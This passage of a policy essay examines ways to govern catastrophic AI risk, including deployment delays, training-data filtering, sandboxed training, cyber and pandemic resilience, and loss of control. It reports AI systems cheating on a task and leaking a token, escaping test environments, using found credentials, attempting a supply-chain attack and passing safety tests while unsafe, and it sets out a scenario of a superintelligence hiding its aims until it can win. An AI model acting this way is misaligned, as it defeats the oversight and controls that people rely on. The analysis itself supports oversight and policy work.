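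| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | about 2 weeks | about 2 months (60–90 days) |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | about 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days) |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

A company gains little by using a new model for research immediately instead of waiting, because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose the new model would make research *s* times as fast. In a wait of *w* days, the company does work that would have taken *w*/*s* days with the new model, so it loses *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days. If the new model makes research 25 percent faster, a 60-day wait loses only 12 days. The loss grows with the speedup from each new model and the number of model generations.

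Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. Still, a 60-day wait would have to gain several times more time than either analysis estimates to provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in his September essay could greatly reduce the risk.

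Olle Häggström, who wants development to stop altogether, considers the 14-day commitment negligible. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and says that slowing down a little won't make it safe. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous level. Even if all research stopped during each wait, six waits of 14 days would gain only 12 weeks. Lifland views the experiment more favorably, partly because it lets a company practice a technique it may later need to use for longer.

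### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also build a model that lacks a particular kind of dangerous knowledge, usually by filtering the training text to remove, for example, documents that would help someone make a biological weapon. Filtering keeps the model from learning the material, whereas a model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, and a user may find a way to get it out.

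The best-known test of filtering training data is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained models on text with dangerous biology removed. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Filtering did not harm unrelated abilities and added less than 1 percent to the computation required. However, the models could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt, where a search tool might put it.

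Anthropic researchers found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). Their filter lowered a model's score on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Random guessing would yield 25 percent, so the filter removed a third of the model's margin above chance. But that margin was small to begin with, which makes it hard to predict the effect on a much stronger model.

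Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. For the same reduction in medical knowledge, this did less damage to other knowledge. Filtering also worked better on larger models. On medical text, the largest filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered one trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

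All three studies used models far smaller than today's frontier systems. A model that can prove new theorems might be able to work out some of the missing facts from the science left in its training data. Filtering also needs a subject with clear boundaries. A developer can list the documents that describe how to make a virus more contagious, but a cyberattack relies mostly on ordinary programming skills, and removing those would take away most of the model's commercial value. Filtering therefore suits biological weapons much better than the grid attack or a loss of control.

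Even in biology, the filter removes knowledge that would help people develop vaccines. An AI developer could keep a second, unfiltered model for vetted researchers, but it would have to guard that model closely.

### Guarding the model and releasing it in stages

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the parameters set during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Preventing release therefore starts with preventing theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organization RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into the building. It also defines five levels of security. The highest should withstand the most capable states, but the report says that reaching that level will take much more investment.

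Open-weight models, whose weights the developer publishes, help researchers and small companies, but the developer can't recall them if they turn out to be dangerous. Filtering the training data matters most for these models because it is one of the few safeguards that remain in copies the developer no longer controls.

A developer that keeps its weights private can release the model in stages and watch for problems before widening access. OpenAI did both with an early language model, GPT-2, in 2019. It published versions of increasing size over nine months and said on releasing the largest that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave researchers time to study the smaller versions, but it couldn't stop others from building the largest one themselves. Two graduate students built their own copy that August, before OpenAI released it, with about $50,000 worth of computing.

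In 2026, staged release begins inside the company that develops the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the stages into research, use by employees and release to outside users, and a model has to pass a safety review before each move. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

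This decision depended on the kind of test that a model can sometimes recognize and pass without being safe. Failing such a test is stronger evidence than passing it, since a model is unlikely to make itself look less safe than it is. A review can therefore catch some unsafe models, but a company shouldn't treat a pass as proof of safety.

The middle stage also brings more exposure than its name suggests. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that once a model has passed the first review, employees may use it with access to the internet and company systems. In Haddon's terms, this partially releases the hazard before any customer has access to the model.

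### Separating the model from what it could damage

OpenAI announced in October that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training, as Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The company now runs these models in sandboxes, which are computing environments that limit what a program can reach. Network barriers surround the sandboxes, so one breach shouldn't be enough for a model to get out. OpenAI also has teams of its own models continually try to escape, so that it can find gaps before another model does.

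The company doesn't claim that escape is impossible. If a model reaches the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job. That is far faster than the two and a half hours in September, although someone or something still has to notice the escape first. Output from frontier research models also stops if the central system becomes unavailable, so they don't keep working unsupervised.

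Pausing work automatically is a move from active to passive protection. Under the August rules, staff who received a top-priority alert had 30 minutes to establish that it was false, and were expected to pause the work if they couldn't. An automatic pause takes effect without anyone having to make that judgment.

Narrow permissions reduce exposure to harm from AI agents already in use. An agent that summarizes a company's email needs to read messages, but it doesn't need to delete them or access payroll. In 2026, according to TechSpot, an internal OpenAI model that was trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task published a researcher's access token, a kind of password, in a public code repository. Narrower permissions would have kept the model from accessing the token.

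But a developer can't limit all of an agent's access alone. OpenAI agents also got into Census Bureau data using developer keys they found online. An agent with internet access can pick up credentials its developer never gave it, so the owners of the systems it could reach have to protect them too.

Isolation is expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring alone takes about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models, and describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". Isolation also makes AI less useful. An agent without internet access can't book a flight or check yesterday's news, and a hospital's AI system can't warn doctors about a drug interaction if it isn't allowed to read patients' prescriptions. Complete isolation is therefore realistic for models in training, but not for most models in use.

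The case for isolating training is still strong. A company can do it alone, without a treaty or a new law, and customers lose little because they aren't using the model yet. California evidently thinks companies need to be forced to act. EconoTimes reports that the state has sued OpenAI because the company's AI agents escaped their test environments at least 80 times, and that it wants a judge to order safeguards.

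### What a delay costs

Amodei himself makes the case against delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine, people who would otherwise have lived will die during any slowdown.

Whether such a delay is acceptable depends on how large a catastrophe it might prevent. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine, and a rule postpones this by four months. About 333,000 people would die as a result. For a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people, the delay saves lives on balance if it lowers the probability by more than about 0.004 percentage points. For one that would kill 5 million, the delay has to lower the probability by nearly 7 points.

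Someone who mainly fears extinction can accept long delays for a small reduction in risk, while someone who mainly fears a severe cyberattack should prefer measures that don't slow medical research. Filtering, guarding weights and isolating training harm patients much less than a general pause does. The case for delay also assumes that the extra time reduces risk, which it won't if companies spend it preparing to go faster afterwards.

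### Cheaper training and rivals that don't stop

Limits on a few large developers work only while others can't build comparable systems. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, matching a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $16 million in four years, even if computers got no cheaper. A cap based on computing power would have to keep tightening and would apply to more and more organizations.

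Open-weight models shorten the time further, since the best are only months behind the leading closed models. OpenAI writes in a cybersecurity plan that frontier hacking ability is unlikely to stay with a few American laboratories for long. Bernardi and colleagues conclude that controlling the development and spread of AI capabilities becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that society must also adapt to those capabilities.

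This is a serious objection to a permanent ban but a weaker one to a delay. An eight-month head start helps if power companies use it to repair the flaws that a new model can find. It does little good if they don't know the model exists, so a developer that holds back a dangerous system should tell defenders what to prepare for. A head start reduces the risk of loss of control only if researchers make real progress on alignment in the meantime.

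Competition also limits what a pause can achieve, because a developer that pauses alone can't delay the technology by more than its lead. If it leads by four months and pauses for a year, it still prevents accidents with its own models, but the second developer reaches the same capability after four months. President Trump used this reasoning about competition when he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China, as Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. That same week, he had agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers.

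Amodei and Lifland respond differently to the rivalry between the United States and China. Amodei wants to slow down without letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and he favors both talks with China and limits on exports. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a slowdown in the United States alone can't be enough. He would pause AI research at once to show China that the United States is serious, then negotiate. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

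The main disagreement is about how long it will take to make superintelligent AI safe. If it takes a year or two, the American lead might cover much of that time, and a treaty would be helpful but not essential. If it takes ten years, no unilateral plan works. Nobody has good evidence on this, which is a reason to start negotiating before the answer is known. OpenAI says it will argue for international methods of deciding when development should slow or stop.

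Amodei hopes that good practices will spread without a treaty. He tells new employees to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and reports that those companies then take more interest in those practices. This could plausibly spread a cheap measure such as publishing test results, but it is less likely to persuade a rival to give up months of sales.

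### Who gains from the rules

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain, according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (2026). A large company can afford evaluators, security teams and a 20 percent monitoring bill, but a small competitor may not survive these expenses. An agreement among the leading companies to slow down could also suppress competition, and calls for a slowdown have already helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit.

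The suspicion is reasonable, since the companies that propose the limits would help to define them. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by exempting developers whose models are far from the frontier and by having an independent agency set the limits. Amodei's plan would also let the government block his own company's training runs. The suspicion applies less to some measures than to others. When OpenAI cuts its own models off from the internet, it takes on the burden itself and keeps nobody out of the market.

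### Governing the model or its use

Most of these measures act on the model or its developer. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that this is often the wrong place to intervene. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from phishing, because the difference depends on information outside the model, such as who receives the email and where its link leads. They would put more of the defense outside the model, such as in email filters. Rules for models can also block good uses, which rules aimed at bad uses can avoid.

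The grid attack supports their view, because the model is only one possible means of carrying it out. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have the stronger argument for most misuse, though less so when a single success would be catastrophic. If one person with a model's help could start a pandemic, an email filter or a later prosecution would come too late, and keeping the knowledge out of the model looks worthwhile.

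They also assume that the AI system is being put to some use that can be governed. The model that got through the DNS filter in September was still in training. It had no customer and nobody had asked it to contact anyone, so a law on how companies use AI in banking or medicine would not have covered it.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggest regulating the companies that develop the most powerful AI instead of individual models that cross a technical threshold. These companies could be identified, for instance, by how much they spend on research. Such a rule would cover training, security and internal use together, and a company couldn't escape it by switching to a training method that the threshold misses. It would not cover someone who downloads an open-weight model and retrains it at home, so those cases still need rules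 on use and defenses at potential targets.

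## Limiting damage from misuse and accidents

Limits on AI models will not prevent all harm. People can download open-weight models, thieves may steal closed ones, and even careful developers have accidents. After most of these harms, hospitals, courts and governments keep working, so a society can deal with the damage and prepare better for the next incident.

Hardening the host makes an attack less damaging. Detection reveals that an attack has begun, response stops it from spreading, and recovery restores what it damaged. Policy papers often call all four "resilience", although the word can have the narrower meaning of surviving and recovering from a harm that has already spread.

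| | Cyberattack on a power company | Outbreak of an engineered virus |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening the host | Fixing software flaws within hours, taking old systems off the internet | Cleaner indoor air, stored masks |
| Detection | Watching for unusual logins day and night | Testing sewage for unfamiliar viruses |
| Response | Cutting control equipment off from the office network | Isolating patients, developing a vaccine |
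| Recovery | Rebuilding computers from tested backups | Rehabilitation, catching up on postponed operations |

### A hardened network against the strongest models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how well hardening a network protects it against the strongest models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls. Unlike in its earlier simulations, AISI did not plant a way in.

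The fictional company does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains that the company's research systems had separate user accounts from the rest of the company, and that software on the machines looked for malicious activity. The models started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login. AISI gave them only the goal of obtaining a scrambled copy of the research administrator's password, which would give them control of the research systems.

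| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI had spent five months building the test network, but the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. No model had beaten AISI's small, weakly defended network until April.

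The conditions favored the attackers. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and no security team, human or AI, responded to alerts. A protection built into Windows was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked recent patches. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into other machines. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

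Nobody was defending the network, so the test measured hardening without any response from defenders. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), AISI says the result doesn't show whether a model could avoid detection or do harm in a live network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks defenders could probably detect such attacks. It also thinks it is possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that don't meet its basic standards.

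The low price matters even if real networks are much harder to break into. Suppose only one real network in a hundred is as vulnerable as the simulated one, and a failed attempt also costs $168. An attacker would still get into one network for about $16,800 on average. Small organizations that were never worth a skilled hacker's time could become targets.

Safeguards make misuse harder for people who use the models through OpenAI. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to get around them, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky.

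Open-weight models have no such monitoring. In tests this year, AISI found that leading open models had about the same hacking ability as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Those tests don't show whether open models will match the latest jumps in closed models' ability, but the NCSC expects them to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027.

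Hardening systems still helps. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39 percent of hard challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult class. Attackers also don't need new weaknesses yet. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, none of which exploited a novel weakness.

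The NCSC advises organizations to disconnect whatever doesn't need the internet, patch the rest within hours instead of days, and replace internet-facing systems they can't patch or monitor. This advice is familiar, but attackers can now more quickly exploit organizations that ignore it.

### Replacing encryption before anyone breaks it

Defenders can also start hardening systems before an attack is possible. Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve, although nobody has built one yet. Cryptographers have designed "post-quantum" replacements, and the US standards agency, NIST, has adopted several. Some of the main ones rely on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions.

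On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published an internal Claude model's results on lattices, including a new attack that would run on a quantum computer. It had shared the results with several cryptographers two weeks earlier. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack falls far short of breaking NIST's current standards.

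The attack matters because its running time grows slowly. If an attack takes about 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size *n*, doubling *n* squares the attacker's work. A quasi-polynomial attack might instead take 2 to the power (log₂ *n*)² steps. Doubling *n* from 1,024 to 2,048 would then raise the work only from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹²¹ steps, so larger keys would add much less security than cryptographers had believed. But these formulas leave out other factors that affect the amount of computation. At the sizes NIST uses, the new attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far from practical.

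CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum systems, because a quantum computer could break today's encryption with far fewer resources than the new attack requires. It expects researchers to improve the attack, so it also advises organizations to use the highest security level they can and to make each encryption scheme easy to replace.

It also encourages combining schemes that rely on different mathematics, which makes them less likely to fail together. Suppose each of two schemes has a 5 percent chance of failing within ten years. If an attacker has to break both and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in that time is 0.25 percent. If both schemes use the same kind of lattice, one discovery could break both, and the second scheme would add almost no protection.

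Secrets that have to last need new encryption before a quantum computer can break the old kind, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and read them later. Suppose data must stay secret for *x* years, replacing the encryption takes *y* years, and the computer arrives in *z* years. Some secrets will leak if *x* + *y* is greater than *z*. A hospital that must protect records for 20 years and needs seven years to change its systems is already late if the computer arrives in less than 27 years.

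Companies and governments have responded to the findings quickly, at least in words. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and others joined the US National Security Agency in urging a fast move. OpenAI and Anthropic also have unpublished cryptographic findings, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public, and they too recommend moving faster (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). Experts assessed the lattice attack within two weeks, but replacing the encryption in banks, phones and power stations takes years.

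### Hardening a population against disease

Hardening against a pandemic means making infections less likely to spread. If each infected person infects *R* others on average, the outbreak grows when *R* is above 1. A measure that prevents a fraction *f* of infections multiplies *R* by 1 − *f*, so the outbreak shrinks once *f* exceeds 1 − 1/*R*. For a virus with an *R* of 2.5, the measure must prevent more than 60 percent of infections.

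Several partial measures can reach this level together. If cleaner indoor air prevented 30 percent of infections and masks prevented 45 percent of the rest, they would prevent 61.5 percent in all. Ventilation, a passive measure, and masks, an active one, can both work against an airborne virus that nobody has identified, whereas a vaccine usually can't.

Clean indoor air is valuable because limits on biological AI models may not hold. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and selective, but might not withstand further training. Ventilation gives people some protection even if someone restores the missing knowledge to a model, and it also reduces ordinary flu.

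### Noticing an attack and telling others

Slow detection allows more damage when attacks are faster. A company whose security staff work nine to five on weekdays leaves its network unattended for 64 hours every weekend, about four times GPT-6.2 Astra's median time in the AISI test. Automatic monitoring can raise an alarm on Saturday night, but either somebody has to be available to act on it or the company has to let software disconnect machines without human approval.

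Detecting an outbreak early can prevent many infections because cases multiply. If infections double every three days, detecting the outbreak two weeks sooner leaves about a twenty-fifth as many cases to contain (2^(14/3) ≈ 25). Doctors may not recognize a new disease until many patients are ill. Sequencing the genetic material in sewage may reveal a virus earlier, because infected people often shed it into sewage, some before they have symptoms. Sequencing can still miss a virus that only a few people in a large city carry.

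An organization that detects an attack must report it to warn others. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points to two international systems that make such reporting easier. The International Health Regulations require countries to report possible health emergencies within set times, and a scale from the International Atomic Energy Agency gives governments common terms for describing nuclear incidents.

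Incident reporting for AI is less developed. Since January 2026, a California law has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The 15-day deadline allows officials to learn from an accident, but a report filed that late can't help stop an attack that takes 15 hours.

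AI agents in one of AISI's evaluations acted against real people and organizations. AISI published an incident report, then described changes to its security and investigated why the Mythos 5 model had attempted an unauthorized supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on). Laboratories that run similar tests can use such reports to look for the same weaknesses before they have an accident.

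### Stopping the spread and repairing the damage

A power company can respond to an intrusion by separating the computers that control its equipment from the rest of its network. This is hard to improvise, because an engineer who disconnects the wrong cable might leave staff unable to see what the grid is doing. In July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign counterparts advised infrastructure operators to build dedicated isolation points in advance, so that they can contain an attack and still provide essential services (Plumb, 2026, *CISA unveils a six-step blueprint for isolating critical infrastructure during cyberattacks*).

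The same preparation works against an AI system that malfunctions, as long as its operators can still shut it down.

In a pandemic, isolating patients and their contacts can slow the spread until a vaccine is ready. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators authorized the first widely used vaccines that December. That was unusually fast for a vaccine, but the virus spread much faster. AI could speed up the design of the next vaccine, but factories would still have to make billions of doses and health workers would have to give them.

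How long recovery takes can determine whether a blackout becomes a catastrophe. Computer backups shorten recovery if the power company has tested them and keeps a copy offline, since an intruder with an administrator's password may be able to delete any copy on the network. After a pandemic, hospitals can treat lasting illness and catch up on postponed operations, but they can't reverse deaths, so biological defense has to rely more on hardening, detection and early response.

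### Why response capacity is undersupplied

The safety policies of leading AI companies are mostly about prevention. They specify how to test a model and when to withhold it, but according to Mengesha, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, they do not cover how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would work together if prevention failed. Even very good safeguards are likely to fail at some point. If a safeguard stops a dangerous situation 99 percent of the time, the chance that it will fail at least once in 100 independent situations is 63 percent.

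Mengesha traces the neglect mainly to incentives. Preparedness benefits society as a whole, but the costs fall on whoever pays for standby staff or slows down a product. Suppose a developer could spend $10 million on emergency preparations that would avert $100 million in expected losses, of which only $5 million would be its own. Society would gain $90 million overall, but the developer would lose $5 million, so it wouldn't spend the money.

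Companies also have reasons not to commit in advance. A published rule such as "we will shut down the service if X happens" exposes their priorities and weakens their position in negotiations with regulators. The threshold is also hard to set, because frequent false alarms erode trust in the rule and missed alarms let harm build up. Even a good warning system deteriorates without continued funding for data and analysts.

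Uncertainty about a danger can also discourage cooperation. Mengesha cites experiments modeled on climate change, in which players had to contribute enough as a group to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. Contributions collapsed when the players didn't know where the threshold was, because each expected less from the others. AI companies are in a similar position, since they disagree about which risks are unacceptable and can't tell what their rivals would do in an emergency.

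Potential targets also underinvest in security. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) attributes British organizations' exposure to "tech on the cheap" and predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. A power company keeps the money it saves on security, but its customers bear most of the cost of a blackout.

### A registry of if-then plans

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which a public authority would run. An independent panel would write a library of emergency scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans for the scenarios relevant to them, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they have set aside. The authority would compare the plans, point out gaps and overlaps, and update the scenarios after exercises and real incidents.

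Suppose criminals steal a frontier model and use it to attack power companies. The four organizations below might file these plans.

| Organization | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | It finds that someone has copied the model | Tell the government's cyber agency within an hour |
| Cyber agency | A power company reports an attack | Warn the other power companies and trace the attackers' cloud accounts |
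| Power company | The cyber agency issues a warning | Search for intruders and isolate control equipment |
| Cloud provider | The cyber agency names an account | Suspend it |

Each plan looks sensible by itself, but they may fail together. The cyber agency has no instructions for handling a call from the developer. It waits for a power company to report an attack, while the power companies wait for its warning before they look for one. A reviewer who compares the plans could find this problem months before anyone steals a model.

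The registry would standardize and time-stamp the plans, so a company could not quietly revise its plan after a crisis. Access could be limited, since a public list of responses would also help attackers. Organizations with good plans might get easier regulatory treatment, public computing resources or government contracts. They could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their trigger was met.

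The bond would have to be large. If honoring a plan means closing a service that earns $50 million a week, a company might prefer to lose a $10 million bond. Mengesha acknowledges that organizations may file impressive plans they can't or won't carry out, that participants may mistake a filed plan for real preparation, and that companies or officials could influence the choice of scenarios for their own benefit. Rival countries are also unlikely to share their plans or weaknesses.

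A first version of the registry, however, would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular tabletop exercises. Nobody has tested whether such a registry improves the response to an AI emergency, but running one in a single country or industry would cost little compared with most of the measures it is meant to coordinate.

### The case for putting resilience first

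Narayanan and Kapoor argued that safety depends more on how people use a model than on the model itself. They go further in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they say resilience should be the overarching approach to catastrophic risks from AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because a new AI method affects the world only after companies build products with it and people reorganize their work around those products. Factory owners took nearly 40 years to benefit fully from electric power because they had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow in dangerous uses, because of regulation and the harm errors can cause. That pace would give society time to find failures and correct them. For example, regulators introduced new curbs on trading after the 2010 flash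 crash.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue from uncertainty, since experts disagree about whether AI will become uncontrollable. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, drastic restrictions could do great harm, for instance by worsening inequality. Repairing software flaws and monitoring diseases is useful whoever is right. They still expect AI to be important, and compare it to electricity and the internet.

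The main weakness of this case is that attackers can adopt AI faster than hospitals can. A criminal group can download a model and try it the same day, without the approval, training and safety evidence that a hospital needs. In AISI's tests, about eight months passed between the first success against a weakly defended network and repeated success against a hardened one.

Defenders may also find AI harder to use than attackers do. David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, argues this in a post covered in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An attacker using an AI agent on somebody else's network doesn't care if it crashes a few machines, but a power company letting one reconfigure its own network has to care a great deal.

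Defenders, however, have achieved more than one might expect from this argument. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. But a fix protects only the organizations that install it, and installing it can take much longer than writing it.

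Resilience also can't be the first priority for a harm that leaves nobody to recover. Mengesha, who wants much more response capacity, still thinks prevention matters most for existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. The dispute over resilience is therefore largely about whether such a system could exist. Whichever side is right, their case for resilience is strong for attacks and accidents that a society can survive.

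### What governments and funders have built

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, takes a more moderate position. It predicts that safeguards will fail in some cases and therefore recommends that societies also become better at absorbing and recovering from harm, for example through stronger critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content and institutions that can respond to new threats.

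Governments have since expanded their preparations, particularly against cyberattacks. The FBI has built a replica town in Huntsville, Alabama, with houses, a hospital and a power company, where it trains staff by simulating ransomware on working systems (Constantin, *The FBI built a fake town to train agents for cyberattacks*, 2026). The US Department of Energy has a testbed called Mjölnir, where power companies considering an AI model can see how easily attackers could manipulate it. In Britain, a coordination center is exploring how the public sector can safely use frontier AI to defend itself (DSIT and NCSC, *When AI Leaves the Lab*, 2026).

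Funding for research on resilience seems small compared with funding for alignment. In 2025, AISI announced 20 grants for systemic safety, which covers how society withstands AI risks. It had offered up to £200,000 per grant, so the total was at most £4 million if it kept to that limit. The Alignment Project, which AISI runs with partners, had raised £27 million by February 2026. These are only two programs, and most spending on resilience probably comes from ordinary security and public health budgets, which aren't labeled as AI safety.

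It is too early to know how much these efforts reduce harm. A training town lets investigators practice, but only a comparison of real or simulated attacks could show whether that practice helps hospitals recover sooner.

### Does resilience excuse reckless release?

A developer could use resilience as an excuse to release a dangerous model, arguing that society will cope. This resembles Peltzman's argument that safer cars make drivers careless.

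The comparison is imperfect because drivers risk their own lives, whereas an AI developer bears only a small part of the harm its model does to others. Better defenses therefore change the developer's own risk very little. These defenses are more likely to affect its behavior indirectly, if regulators and the public become more willing to accept risky releases.

In August, OpenAI warned the public and security specialists that its models might soon reach a new level of hacking ability. In November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards, after rating the model "Critical" for cyber risk. About two weeks later, the NCSC told organizations that any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. Defenders had several months' warning, but many were evidently not ready.

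The warning was useful, but it did not transfer OpenAI's responsibility to the people it warned. Suppose a release forces 100,000 organizations to spend $20,000 each on faster patching. The developer pays none of that $2 billion. A developer that counts on society's defenses should therefore have to show that they already exist, for instance that the makers of widely used software have fixed the flaws its model can find and that most users have installed the fixes. A regulator could require this evidence before allowing wider access.

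The objection is a good reason to control releases, but it doesn't justify neglecting defenses, because power companies need working backups whether or not one developer holds back a dangerous model.

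## Whether anything can be done once control of an AI is lost

An AI system that escaped everyone's control might foresee how the institutions that limit the damage from other attacks would respond, and weaken them before they acted. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, argue that no response could work against a sufficiently capable system. Other researchers think people could reverse some losses of control at great cost, and have started to plan for those cases.

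### The argument that there is no second try

Yudkowsky wrote in an earlier essay, *AGI Ruin*, that failing on "the first really dangerous try" is fatal. He and Soares set out the full case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It concerns a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than people, whose goals differ from what its developers intended. They make four claims about it:

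1. It would be so much more capable than people that it would win any conflict with them.
2. It would behave well, and prepare out of sight, until it expected to win.
3. Once it acted, it would succeed before people could organize a response.
4. Nobody would be left in a position to try again.

If all four are true, nothing in the post-event row of the matrix can help, however early people install it. All effort should then go to measures that act before the event. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt frontier AI development.

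*A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the book's website, argues that good test results aren't reassuring because, as Carlsmith also noted, developers have to judge an AI system's motives in safe situations. It compares this to making a co-worker named Bob the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would abuse real power. Bob knows the townspeople can still stop him, so his good behavior proves little.

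Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* adds examples from spaceflight. NASA lost the Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. The likely cause was fuel vapor that had leaked and built up over eleven months in space, under conditions that tests on Earth could not fully reproduce. Engineers could send new software to the Viking 1 lander by radio, but a 1982 update meant to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could then no longer receive updates, so the engineers could not correct the mistake.

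### Doubts about each claim

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the claim about capability with a comparison to the chess program Stockfish, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Nobody can predict Stockfish's moves, but anyone can predict that it will beat a human player. However, chess players start with equal pieces, and a grandmaster who starts a queen ahead has a good chance even against a program. In a conflict with an AI system, people would start with control of the power stations, factories and armies. The outcome would also depend on how much of that control the system had gained before anyone noticed.

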